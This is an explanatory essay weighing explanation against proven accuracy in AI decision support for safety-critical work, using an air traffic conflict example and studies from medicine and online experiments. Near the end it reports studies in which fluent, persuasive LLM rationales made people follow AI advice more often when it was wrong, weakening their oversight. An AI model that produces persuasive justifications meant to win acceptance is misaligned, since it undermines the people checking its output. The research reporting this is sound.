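# Explanation or proven performance: what users of AI decision support need in safety-critical work

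## What is the disagreement about?

Decision-support tools help a person choose what to do, but the person still makes the choice and is responsible for it. In safety-critical work such as air traffic control and nursing, these tools have long given warnings and displayed data. Tools that use artificial intelligence (AI) now also propose solutions, called advisories, which the user may accept, change or reject. The people who build, study and use these systems disagree about what should come with an advisory. Some think the user needs to know why the AI proposes a solution. Others think the user needs an accurate solution from a system proven in tests and in use, and that the reasons matter much less.

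Suppose two airliners, A and B, are flying level at 35,000 feet on tracks that cross at a right angle. Both fly at 480 knots, which is 8 nautical miles a minute (a nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres). A is 40 miles from the crossing point and B is 44. If nobody acts, they will pass 2.8 miles apart in a little over five minutes, which is too close. An AI system proposes to the controller that B turn left by 10 degrees. She has other aircraft to watch and about a minute for this pair. The disagreement is over what else, if anything, her screen should show before she accepts or refuses the proposal.

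### The controller's task

An air traffic controller has to prevent collisions and keep traffic orderly, according to *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026). Each controller does this for one sector, a block of airspace with its own traffic patterns. Controllers must train and qualify for their particular sector, according to *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026), a study of two UK operations rooms. En route, between the climb after departure and the approach to landing, aircraft must stay at least either 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, 2026). In the US, the FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* sets the same 5-mile minimum for most en-route radar control below 60,000 feet, with 10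 miles at and above that height and 3 miles in some lower airspace close to a radar.

A conflict is a prediction that two aircraft will come closer than this minimum. SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection*, an article in an online reference work on aviation safety, describes how controllers find one. They look first for aircraft at the same level, then rule out the pairs that clearly cannot meet, then work out the smallest distance between the aircraft in each remaining pair. The closest point of approach (CPA) is strictly the point at which two aircraft are nearest to each other, but researchers commonly use the term for the distance between them at that point.

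The arithmetic is simple enough for a controller to do part of it in her head. SKYbrary's *Vectoring Geometry* gives the distance between the aircraft at the moment when the first one reaches the crossing point:

D = (D2 − D1) + (V1 − V2) × t1

D1 and D2 are the two aircraft's distances from the crossing point, V1 and V2 are their speeds, and t1 is the time the first aircraft takes to reach it. A and B fly at the same speed, so the second term is zero and D is 44 − 40 = 4 miles. The gap then keeps shrinking because B is still approaching the point that A has just left. For equal speeds and a right-angled crossing, the rule of thumb is to subtract another 30 per cent, which gives the 2.8 miles.

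The controller can resolve the conflict by changing one aircraft's level or speed, or by turning it (vectoring). A standard technique is to aim the later aircraft at the earlier one's current position, so that it passes behind. In the example, the controller would turn B to the left. SKYbrary describes detection as arguably the most complex part of the job and resolution as relatively straightforward once the controller has identified the conflict. If so, an experienced controller may see at a glance why a simple advisory makes sense, and anyone explaining it to her has to find something she does not already know.

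Software has supported this work for years. Some tools warn of a conflict several minutes ahead, and a "what-if" probe tests an instruction before the controller gives it. Some systems already suggest a turn. Newer research systems manage whole sectors in simulation. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes one of them, Mallard, which simulates every aircraft's plan forward, resolves the earliest predicted conflict, and then simulates the airspace again to check whether the fix has created another.

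An advisory from such a system has several parts. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. The advisories differed in their timing, the aircraft to be turned, the direction and size of the turn, and the closest point of approach (CPA) the turn aimed for. Controllers could take an advisory unchanged, adjust the heading by a few degrees, reverse the direction of the turn or switch to a change of altitude. Only the later round of simulations had a button for rejecting an advisory. A study's acceptance rate therefore depends partly on which of these responses it counts as acceptance.

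### Three displays of one advisory

The table shows three ways to present the turn for B. The distances follow from the geometry of the example, assuming there is no wind and B turns at once.

| Display | What the controller reads |
|---|---|
| Solution only | Turn B left 10 degrees now. |
| Solution with predicted CPA | Turn B left 10 degrees now. CPA 8.0 miles; without the turn, 2.8 miles. |
| Solution with reasons | Turn B left 10 degrees now. A reaches the crossing point first, so B should pass behind it. A right turn of 10 degrees would take B in front of A, with a CPA of 2.4 miles. A left turn of 5 degrees would give 5.4 miles, a thin margin. In three minutes' time the proposed turn would give only 5.0 miles. |

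An explanation is information about why the AI proposes a particular solution or why it does not propose another. The display with reasons contains an explanation by any interpretation, but most of that explanation consists of predicted distances for turns that the AI did not propose.

Transparency is how much of the system's workings or reasoning is visible, whether or not the user understands it. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) tested advisories from a genetic algorithm, a program that generates large numbers of candidate solutions by combining earlier ones and discards the weaker ones. It scores each candidate on how long any conflict lasts, how far the aircraft fly and how many turns they make. A screen that listed every candidate with its scores would be highly transparent but useless to someone with a minute to decide. *Do ATCOs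 Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an explanation without transparency: the message that two flight paths will converge at 30,000 feet in five minutes explains an alert but reveals nothing about the program that produced it. The literature does not use the terms consistently. Procter and colleagues treat explainability as one of two parts of transparency, and the European aviation regulator has its own definition of explainability.

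Evidence of performance shows that a system's solutions work, but not how the system found them. It may be test results, a track record or a check of the outcome in the case at hand. None of the three displays contains a track record, such as "in 10,000 simulated crossings of this kind, the system's turns kept the aircraft at least 5 miles apart in all but two" (the numbers are invented). A controller would normally see a track record in training, long before her shift.

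The display with the predicted CPA is hard to classify, so either side can cite it as support. Hurter and colleagues put the minimum distance between the aircraft on their plainest display, which they called the "black box" and described as "not an explanation by itself". Westin and colleagues used a baseline that showed only the proposed heading, and they included the target CPA in the text added at the highest level of transparency. A controller who asks only for the CPA would therefore be satisfied with the black box in Hurter's experiment but would be asking for an explanation in Westin's.

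Interviews run into the same difficulty. When Fennedy and colleagues asked eight controllers to rank eleven goals for which they might want explanations, the goal that came out on top was to know whether the advisory is safe, and the card for it named the CPA and the safety margin. An advocate of explanation can cite this as a need for reasons, and an advocate of proven performance can reply that these controllers wanted to know the result. (With so few participants, the differences in ranking were not statistically significant.)

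One sensible reading of the middle display favours neither camp. A predicted CPA is a check of the outcome, so it is evidence of performance, but it is weak evidence when it comes from the same program that proposed the turn. If the program uses the wrong wind data, both the turn and the predicted 8.0 miles will be wrong. The figure is stronger evidence when a separate tool calculates it or the controller measures the distance herself.

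### What the studies measure

Experiments on these displays measure several factors that contribute to safety, but rarely safety itself. Readers can easily mistake a gain in one factor for a gain in all of them.

Understanding is the user's grasp of the solution and of why the AI proposes it. Researchers usually measure it by asking users to rate it, which captures whether they feel they understand. Trust is an attitude, the user's confidence in the tool. Acceptance is either adopting an advisory, which is a behaviour, or being willing to use the tool, which is an intention. Workload is the mental effort the job requires. Reliance is what the user does with the advice, and it is appropriate when she accepts correct advice and rejects wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance.

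Acceptance, trust and safety do not always go together. The 21 experts and trainees whom Hurter and colleagues tested rated the black box as significantly more acceptable than either of two displays with more information, but their trust ratings did not differ significantly among the three. Procter and colleagues concluded that a software agent may be transparent and safe and still not win controllers' trust if its controlling falls below their professional standards. Controllers who watched two agents run a simulated sector in their study complained that one kept an aircraft on assigned headings when the aircraft could have resumed its own navigation.

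Hurter and colleagues also report a strong correlation between acceptance and "human performance", but the performance scores came from the participants' own questionnaire answers, for instance on whether the tool would help them to solve conflicts faster. People who like a tool tend to rate everything about it highly, so the correlation is weak evidence that they make better decisions with a tool they accept.

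Even a count of correct decisions can mislead. Imagine 100 advisories, of which 90 are good and 10 are bad. With a plain display, a controller accepts 80 of the good ones and 2 of the bad ones, so she responds correctly 88 times. With a more persuasive display, she accepts all 100. Acceptance rises from 82 to 100 and correct responses from 88 to 90, but she now accepts 10 bad advisories instead of 2. Accepting a bad advisory may cause two aircraft to lose separation, whereas refusing a good one means some extra work for her, since she must solve the conflict herself.

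A better decision about one conflict also does not guarantee a safer sector. Controllers debriefed by Hurter and colleagues worried about cognitive tunnelling, in which a person studies one display so closely that she loses track of everything else. The experiment gave them up to 60 seconds with each proposal and no other traffic to manage, so it could not show how often this would happen. Actual losses of separation are too rare for an experiment with a few dozen people and a handful of conflicts to detect a change in how often they occur.

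### The positions

The case for explanation starts from the controller's responsibility for every instruction she gives. She cannot tell from a system's average success whether the advisory on her screen is one of its failures. If she can see what the AI has taken into account, she may notice what it has left out, such as turbulence on the new heading. Hurter and colleagues start from this position, calling understanding the model and explaining its results "essential requirements in every life-critical domain". People often add a weaker argument about acceptance. Shahina Begum, a researcher on the same project, said in CORDIS's *Building trust in air traffic management AI* that the approach was to make AI more acceptable by making it more explainable, as well as reliable. Greater acceptance is a reason to expect wider use, but it makes use safer only if the advisories that people come to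 accept are good ones.

The other side argues that the controller needs B to pass at least 5 miles from A, and that a turn that achieves this is a good turn however the AI arrived at it. Reasons take time to read, and the AI can give a convincing reason for a bad turn. On this view, she needs proof, from conditions like those in her own sector, that the system's turns work. Aviation already accepts something close to this when time is shortest. The airborne collision-avoidance system TCAS, which works independently of controllers, instructs a pilot to climb or descend when a collision risk becomes imminent, and the pilot follows without waiting for an explanation. Whether such examples settle the matter is as much a philosophical question as a practical one, because it depends on what makes it reasonable to rely on a process one cannot inspect.

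Existing practice in the operations room has elements of both positions. The controllers whom Procter and Rouncefield observed relied on tools' track records and on checks of the outcome. They knew from their own and their colleagues' experience in which unusual cases a tool needed checking, and they compared one tool's output with another's. They also drew on their understanding of how a tool works, and they were trained never to rely solely on tools when making a decision.

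A third position is that what users need depends on the task. All eight controllers in the study by Fennedy and colleagues wanted explanations for writing a report after the event. When they already agreed with the advisory, seven did not need an explanation, and the eighth wanted one only on demand. The debriefings by Hurter and colleagues also suggested that explanation suits planning and training, while a plain solution suits live traffic. This position fits the interviews well, but participants were saying what they would want, mostly in imagined situations. Because "it depends" is compatible with any result, the position is worth testing only if its proponents specify beforehand which circumstances matter. The likeliest candidates are the kind of conflict, which aircraft gets priority, and how much time the user has to decide.

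## Why might proven accuracy be enough, and why might it not?

Much of the argument comes from medicine. A doctor who receives a diagnosis from an opaque program, one whose steps no person can follow, is in much the same position as a controller who receives an advisory with no explanation. Both have to act without knowing how the program reached its conclusion, and both will answer for the result. But not all of the medical debate applies to air traffic control.

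### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is sure even now why lithium steadies a patient's mood. They had good grounds for using both drugs because patients got better. The philosopher Alex John London defended opaque AI in a similar way in 2019. Doctors often can't explain why a treatment works, he argued, so it is unreasonable to demand an explanation from a program. On this view, if a hospital picks a less accurate program because it is easier to explain, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have unnecessary tests. Buijsman (2026) sets out London's argument and then opposes it in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*.

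Doctors have also relied on plausible theories that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep the cancer from coming back. Clinical trials eventually showed that this belief was false.

Proven accuracy might not be enough because a program can meet an input unlike anything in its tests and fail without warning. Buijsman gives the example of Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. Defenders of opaque systems can answer that medical treatments face the same problem, since patients in a clinic often differ from those in the trial. In both cases, the remedy is to approve the product only for tested uses.

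London also limits his own argument, in words that Buijsman quotes, to "domains where our knowledge of underlying causal systems is lacking". That excludes two aircraft on crossing tracks, because the geometry is exact and a reason for the turn is easy to give. But nobody knows well how the wind will change, how a storm will move, or how quickly a pilot will respond. The comparison with lithium is closer for advisories that depend mostly on those things.

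### Reliability as a reason for belief

Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that a doctor is entitled to believe the output of a program she cannot follow if the program is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. This theory is called computational reliabilism. They imagine a program, dose-AI, that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Because dose-AI is reliable, the doctor is entitled to believe that a dose is right even if no one can say how the program calculated it.

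The evidence of reliability comes from outside the program. Developers compare its output with known solutions and experimental data, and check whether a result reflects something real or is only an artefact of how they built the model. They also consider past successes and failures and the judgement of experts in the field. The formal statement of the theory adds that the next set of results is more likely to be trustworthy if it comes from a reliable system than if it comes from an unreliable one that was lucky with the first set. A short run of successes proves little, because a system whose advisories are right only nine times in ten still has about one chance in three of getting ten in a row right.

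Reliability in this sense requires more than a good test score. Buijsman gives the example of a program that rates people's criminality from pictures of their faces. It might do well on a technical test and still fall short of the reliabilist's standard, because experts know that the shape of a face doesn't indicate criminality. But applying that standard requires knowing what input the program uses, so even relying on proven performance requires a little transparency.

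Durán and Jongsma also argue against transparency directly. Suppose a hospital adds a second program to show which features of a mole led the first one to diagnose a melanoma. The doctor cannot follow the second program either, so she has no better reason to believe its display than to believe the diagnosis. This is a good argument against claims about what went on inside the program, but it does not apply to reasons that the user can check for herself. If the screen shows that A will reach the crossing point first, the controller can check this on her radar, regardless of how the program produced it.

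Durán and Jongsma are not quite consistent about transparency. They present reliabilism as a theory that does not require it, yet they also propose transparency as a further sign of reliability and at one point call it necessary. In *Response to our reviewers*, they acknowledge that critics worried about the relation between reliabilism and transparency.

Durán and Jongsma concede that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for acting on a result, as opposed to believing it. Suppose a program correctly detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Out of caution, one doctor might give antibiotics at once, while another might wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. The program's reliability is not enough to decide between them. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) also emphasize this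 gap between justified belief and justified action. They find some of the reliabilist arguments persuasive but "still see reasons for fear". Similarly, a controller may fully believe that the turn will keep B 8 miles from A, but refuse it because it points B at a storm.

### Explanations that mislead

The case for performance has so far treated explanations as dispensable, and some doctors and computer scientists think they can also do harm. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reviewed the explanation techniques then available for medical AI. In many of these, a program makes the diagnosis and a separate method then tries to account for it. Ghassemi and colleagues showed how such methods can fail in ways that cause problems for decisions about individual patients. They recommended rigorous validation instead,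 both internal and external (on data from other sources), and cautioned against requiring explainability for clinical use.

Their main targets included heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the result. Later medical papers give examples of the problems. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) describes maps that highlight surgical staples, pen marks and scanner artefacts. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* (2026) reports that a little noise in a heart trace can shift the highlighted region without changing the diagnosis. According to *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* (2023), many maps simply trace edges. Dermatologists check the border of a mole for signs of melanoma, so a map that traces edges will look meaningful whatever the program did. Babic and colleagues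 call the resulting state of mind "ersatz understanding", as quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*.

A heat map that highlights a staple may be wrong, though, or it may correctly show that the program is diagnosing from the staple, which would be a serious fault. *Radiomics and deep learning for immune checkpoint inhibitor outcomes* (2026) sensibly suggests that heat maps can help developers and auditors find suspicious behaviour to investigate. It also suggests that a model can be useful to clinicians without a full account of its mechanism if its calibration, safety and performance on outside data are adequate.

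In air traffic control, an after-the-fact explanation could describe the aircraft correctly but misstate why the program chose a maneuver. Suppose the screen gives "B should pass behind A" as the reason for a left turn, but the program chose left because the route was slightly shorter. The discrepancy doesn't matter if the controller only wants to know whether this turn is safe, but it misleads her if she wants to know when the program is likely to go wrong, because she will expect the program to send the later aircraft behind every time.

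### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that the weakness of after-the-fact explanations is a reason to stop using opaque models. She wanted developers to build models that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules. Durán and Jongsma report that she would exclude opaque models entirely from sensitive work such as medicine. Her argument is attractive because an explanation that differs from the model will sometimes be wrong about it, and one that always matched the model could replace it.

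For the crossing aircraft, a readable model might be the rule "turn whichever aircraft arrives later towards the other's present position, by the smallest of 5, 10 or 15 degrees that gives a closest point of approach of at least 7 miles". For A and B, the rule gives B the 10-degree left turn. The rule fully explains the recommendation, and a controller could learn it in training and never need to see it on her screen.

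Durán and Jongsma reply that calling for interpretable models does not settle whether such models would defeat the purpose of having AI. If an opaque model finds patterns that no short list of rules can express, the interpretable model will make more mistakes. How often this happens is an empirical question, and Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) found slightly higher scores in studies that included explainability (0.916) than in those that did not (0.891), but the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the studies that included explainability did so by adding heat maps to an existing network. Heat maps do not change the network's output, so the comparison cannot show whether an interpretable model would do as well.

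Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network predicted deaths among pneumonia patients more accurately than the alternatives, but ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other people. The data were correct, because hospitals send asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and that care saves them. Anyone who used the ranking to decide who needed intensive care would have sent the wrong people home. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London argued that the network had not made a mistake, since it predicted deaths under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a decision on which nobody had tested it. Both responses would protect the patients, but London's works only if somebody realises that predicting deaths and allocating beds are different tasks, and reading the model is one way to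 realise it.

### Reasons owed to other people

Some philosophers would require explanations even if these made no difference to results. Buijsman calls their arguments procedural because they concern how people reach a decision, not its outcome. Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to informed self-advocacy, so they need to know the rules by which others decide about them, both to pursue their own goals within those rules and to get mistakes corrected. Seth Lazar is concerned with legitimacy. He argues that AI gives some people power over others, and that those with power owe reasons for how they use it, even when they use it well. Chan argues similarly that, in medicine, respecting patients' autonomy includes being able to explain a recommended treatment to them.

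Durán and Jongsma accept the concern about autonomy but blame a lack of choice rather than opacity. A program that always recommends the treatment with the longest expected survival serves a patient badly if she cares more about avoiding suffering. A ranked list of treatments with their risks and side effects would let her choose, and the program could remain opaque because the doctor has to explain the treatments, not the algorithm. As for responsibility, doctors are already responsible for their use of MRI scanners that they do not fully understand.

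The comparison with a scanner is imperfect because a scanner only produces an image, and the doctor who interprets it can give reasons for her diagnosis. When a program produces the diagnosis and she adopts it, she may have no reasons of her own to give. Publishing the system's goals, error rates and known biases would help people object to the system as a whole, but Buijsman points out that this would not help someone challenge a decision in their own case.

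These arguments have less force in an air traffic operations room than on a ward, where a nurse often has the patient in front of her asking for an explanation. The passengers on aircraft B have little stake in whether it turns left or right, and no chance to object. The controller may have to justify the turn to investigators, and the controllers Fennedy and colleagues interviewed all wanted explanations for that kind of report. But a log she can open after her shift would meet this need without using any of the minute she has to resolve the conflict.

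### From an accurate program to a good decision

Buijsman assumes, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter. The relevant outcome is then the final decision, and in high-stakes work a person within an institution usually makes it with the program's help. The program's accuracy alone does not determine how often that person is right.

Buijsman draws on an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then saw the output of a program that was right 86 per cent of the time and could change their answers. They kept their own answer in 72 per cent of disagreements. He reports that they scored 55.5 per cent without the AI and 53.9 per cent with it. This fall is hard to believe, because people who switch to a much better adviser's answer in 28 per cent of disagreements should gain several points unless they switch mainly when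 the adviser is wrong. Still, participants kept their own answers often enough to support his argument, because their decisions missed most of the benefit of the program's greater accuracy.

A more accurate program does not always lead to better decisions. In Dell'Acqua's study, 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 job candidates with AI help. Those given a program that was 85 per cent accurate did worse overall than those given one that was 75 per cent accurate. They also spent less time and clicked less, which suggests they had stopped checking its advice.

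London's side has a good reply to both studies. They show that accuracy alone does not guarantee good decisions, but they do not show that explanations would have helped. Better training, feedback on past results or a different division of work might do as much. Buijsman concedes that the explanation methods in common use bring little or no improvement. He suggests that they fail because they do not give people any real understanding, as people who see them are no better at predicting what the program will do next. That may be true, but it makes his claim difficult to refute, since he can put any failure down to a poor explanation. More useful are the few studies he cites in which researchers designed explanations that made the output easier to check, and overreliance fell. (Whether explanations can expose wrong advice in general is a question for experiments.)

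Institutions also have to learn from mistakes. When B's turn leads to a loss of separation, investigators will want to know whether the program had bad wind data, miscalculated how fast the aircraft would turn, or gave too much weight to delay relative to distance. If they have only a log of outputs, they can look for patterns across many errors, which is how one can guess that the moon's colour and shape caused Tesla's software to make errors, but subtler faults may leave no obvious pattern. Buijsman argues that a system which starts out slightly less accurate but is easier to correct may be better after a few years. He offers no measurements of the size of this effect, and he admits that engineers often cannot make a targeted repair even when they know why a system failed.

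His conclusion is also narrower than the title of his paper suggests. He grants that if an opaque system still leads to better results despite all these difficulties, there is no outcome-based argument against it. He mainly wants people to be able to explain the *decision*, which they can sometimes do without explaining the AI. One sepsis program suggests which tests to run next, and the doctor makes the diagnosis from the results of tests that she understands. At one insurance company, a program pays claims that score highly and passes all others to an employee, who judges them without AI help. In air traffic control, a similar tool would point out which pair of aircraft to look at and let the controller decide how to turn them.

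The insurance example puts Buijsman at odds with part of the medical literature. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of arguments on both sides, finds the case against black boxes compelling when they act autonomously, but not for every medical tool that lacks explanations. Buijsman accepts an opaque program that acts alone on safe cases, and worries most about a person whose job is to check its output, as an air traffic controller must do with an advisory.

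### A break-even calculation

Simple arithmetic, with invented numbers, shows when an explanation would improve decisions. Let p be the probability that an advisory is correct. Suppose that adding an explanation cuts the user's acceptance of wrong advice by 20 percentage points, as intended, but also cuts her acceptance of correct advice by 5 points, because explanations sometimes raise needless doubts. Suppose also that she finds a correct solution herself 70 per cent of the time after rejecting wrong advice, and another correct solution 90 per cent of the time after rejecting correct advice.

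The explanation gains a correct decision when she rejects wrong advice and then gets it right. It loses one when she rejects right advice and then gets it wrong. The net change in the share of correct decisions is

(1 − p) × 0.7 × 0.2 − p × 0.1 × 0.05

This is about +0.2 percentage points at p = 0.95 and about −0.4 at p = 0.99. The break-even point is near p = 0.966, or 28 right advisories for every wrong one.

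This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. Suppose instead that accepting wrong advice does ten times as much harm as one of the user's own errors, because she stops watching a conflict she believes she has solved. Each wrong advisory she newly rejects then prevents 10 units of harm, minus the average of 0.3 units that her own errors cause in its place. The break-even point rises to about 99.7 per cent.

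| Advice right | Correct decisions gained | Correct decisions lost | Net change | Net saving if accepted wrong advice costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 140.0 | 45.0 | +95.0 | +1,895.0 |
| 95% | 70.0 | 47.5 | +22.5 | +922.5 |
| 99% | 14.0 | 49.5 | −35.5 | +144.5 |
| 99.9% | 1.4 | 50.0 | −48.6 | −30.6 |

The figures are for 10,000 advisories, and the last column is in units of one error by the user.

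Advocates of performance can conclude from this that explanations become less useful as systems improve, and that a good enough system is better off without them. But "good enough" may mean 99.7 per cent accuracy rather than 97, and someone has to establish the figure by testing in conditions like the user's own. That accuracy also has to hold in the case at hand. A system that is right 99 per cent of the time overall might be right only 90 per cent of the time near thunderstorms, and explanations would be worth showing there even if the only aim were to reduce errors. This favours showing reasons only in conditions where the system is known to be weaker.

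Advocates of explanation have to show that their explanations lower acceptance of wrong advice much more than acceptance of right advice. Evidence that users feel better informed does not show this. A rise in correct decisions does not show it either, because a persuasive explanation can increase correct decisions while also leading users to accept more wrong advice, as in the earlier example of 100 advisories.

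The user's skill also matters. If an experienced controller who rejects a good turn always finds another good one, the loss term is zero and an explanation never turns a correct decision into a wrong one. It still takes her time and attention, which the calculation leaves out, and in real-time control that may be the larger drawback.

### Information that the user can use

How far an explanation separates right advice from wrong depends on whether it holds information that the user needs and does not already have. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, make this idea precise using decision theory. They describe a decision by the possible states of the world (this turn is safe or it is not), the actions available (accept or reject), and a score u(a, s) for taking action a in state s. They then calculate how well an ideally rational agent could do with different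 amounts of information. An agent who knows only how often each state occurs will take the same best action every time and score

R₀ = max over a of E[u(a, s)]

An agent who also sees the details x of each case, and knows exactly what they imply, will score

R(X) = E over x of { max over a of E[u(a, s) | x] }

The difference, R(X) − R₀, is the most that better use of the information could add. Guo and colleagues call it the theoretic value of explanation, and anyone can estimate it from past cases before users see an explanation. If an advisory system is right 99 per cent of the time and every error counts the same, a user who always accepts its advice scores 0.99, and an explanation could add at most 0.01. If wrongly accepting advice is penalised ten times as heavily, the possible gain is also ten times as large.

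They also prove that an ideal agent who has the details of the case and the program's output can learn nothing more from an explanation, because the program computes the explanation from those two things. Explanations can therefore help only people who miss something in the data or lack the time to work it out, which includes everyone, and especially a controller with one minute. The proof also assumes that the user has all of the program's data. If the AI uses a wind forecast that is not on the controller's screen, she learns something new from an explanation that mentions the wind.

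The human-complementary value is the part of the possible gain from an explanation that people's unaided decisions do not already capture. The behavioural value is the change in people's actual performance when they receive the explanation.

Guo and colleagues applied these measures to two published experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the available information. Heat maps that marked influential words raised accuracy by 10 points (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 13), and similar example reviews raised it by 8 (4 to 11). Heat maps that marked random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10). Random highlighting gives no reasons, so most of the improvement with the real heat maps may not have come from their content. Perhaps the coloured words made people read more carefully or more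 willing to follow the AI.

In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive or negative. None of the four kinds of explanation helped by more than about one point. The clearest effect was a two-point loss on beer reviews when the display gave explanations for both possible answers. The explanations contained almost no information that people had not already used. Guo and colleagues argue that their method would have predicted the failure before anyone ran the study.

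Both tasks involved reading short texts, which is very different from working at a radar screen, and two experiments cannot show how well the method predicts. Still, its practical advice takes little effort to follow. Designers should first record what users decide without explanations, then choose explanations that supply what those decisions miss. An experienced controller is more likely to miss the wind on the new heading, or an aircraft that has not yet entered her sector, than the fact that A will arrive first.

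## In experiments, does explanation or accuracy improve decisions more?

To show whether explanations improve decisions, an experiment needs three groups: one that works unaided, one that sees the AI's advice, and one that sees the same advice with an explanation. Suppose air traffic controllers resolve 80 of 100 conflicts well when working alone, 90 with advice, and 91 with advice and an explanation. Without the advice-only group, a researcher would find a gain of 11 conflicts and might credit it to the explanations, although the advice alone produced 10 of them. To compare the effect of explanation with that of accuracy, the researcher also has to vary how accurate the advice is.

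### Plain advice and advice with a rule

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) ran the three-group comparison with 300 people recruited online. Half judged from census records whether someone had a high income, and the other half judged whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. Each person judged 50 cases and learned after each one whether the answer was right. The explanation was a short rule listing the facts that were enough to determine the program's prediction. An invented example is "married, has a degree, works more than 45 hours a week".

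On the income task, people who saw the program's advice did better than unaided people, whether the advice came alone or with a rule. The two groups with advice did not differ significantly (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, none of the three groups differed significantly. The program was right only 69 per cent of the time on that task, compared with 84 per cent on the income task. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the group given advice alone, they could reasonably but wrongly have concluded that explanations improve decisions.

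The program's accuracy mattered much more. For each extra percentage point of program accuracy on the cases a participant happened to get, the participant scored about 0.7 points higher. This comparison is not quite fair, though, because the researchers did not assign people to more and less accurate programs. The program's accuracy varied with the task and with which cases came up by chance, and sets of cases on which the program does well may also be easier for people. The analysis left out the unaided group, whose scores could have shown how much of the link came from easy cases.

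The experiment could also easily have missed a benefit of three or four points from explanations, because each group had 50 people and scores had a standard deviation of about 11 points. The rules also restated facts already on the participants' screens, so the analysis by Guo and colleagues suggests they would help little.

Participants followed the program more often when it was right than when it was wrong, but the rules did not make them better at telling right advice from wrong. Only 14 of the 200 people with advice scored higher than the program on the same cases, ten with plain advice and four with rules.

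Participants' descriptions of their own methods give reason for caution about relying on interviews. Only 16 of the 200 reported relying mainly on the program, and 80 described their method without mentioning it. People who did not mention the program were about as accurate as people who did. If people don't notice what influences their decisions in an experiment, controllers may not be able to predict what would influence theirs.

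### Explanations that persuade

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, can explain a prediction in a fluent paragraph instead of a bare rule. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested such paragraphs on 320 people, who judged either incomes or whether a student would pass a course. OpenAI's GPT-4o made the predictions and was right in roughly 67 to 76 per cent of cases. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw a paragraph in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

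The paragraphs made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.44), but they made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive paragraphs slowed people down and made them worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones. Timing began only after the whole paragraph had appeared on the screen, so any such delay was in addition to the time the text took to appear. Both would use up part of the time for a controller with one minute to resolve a conflict.

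It may seem odd that people can follow an AI more often and be no more accurate, when the AI is right most of the time. Simple arithmetic explains it. In a task with two possible answers, a person who follows the AI is right whenever the AI is right. Suppose that an explanation makes people follow the AI d percentage points more often, whether or not it is right, and that the AI is right with probability p. Their accuracy then changes by

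p × d − (1 − p) × d = (2p − 1) × d

If an explanation raises compliance by 5 percentage points and the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, correct decisions rise by 2 points, which is too small a gain for most experiments to detect. If the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, they rise by 4.5 points. As in the earlier example of 100 advisories, this gain would hide a rise in acceptance of wrong advice.

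Something like this seems to have happened in a field experiment at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for ventures that tackle social problems. In the experiment, 228 reviewers, 72 of them experts, screened 48 real entries to a competition on health equity. They worked either without help from GPT-4, with only its recommendation to pass or fail the entry, or with that recommendation and a written rationale. The rationale was a plausible justification that came from the same text-generation process as the recommendation. The researchers did not claim that it described how GPT-4 had reached the recommendation.

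*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), an early account, reported that reviewers with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than unaided reviewers. Seeing the AI's rationale made no significant difference for objective criteria, which reviewers could check against facts. For subjective criteria, reviewers followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when they saw a rationale, and experts were as susceptible as everyone else.

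A later paper on the same experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), evaluates the quality of 3,002 decisions. Reviewers in both AI groups did better than unaided reviewers, but those given rationales did no better than those given only recommendations. The team also found some evidence that rationales made reviewers more likely to reject unconventional entries with high potential.

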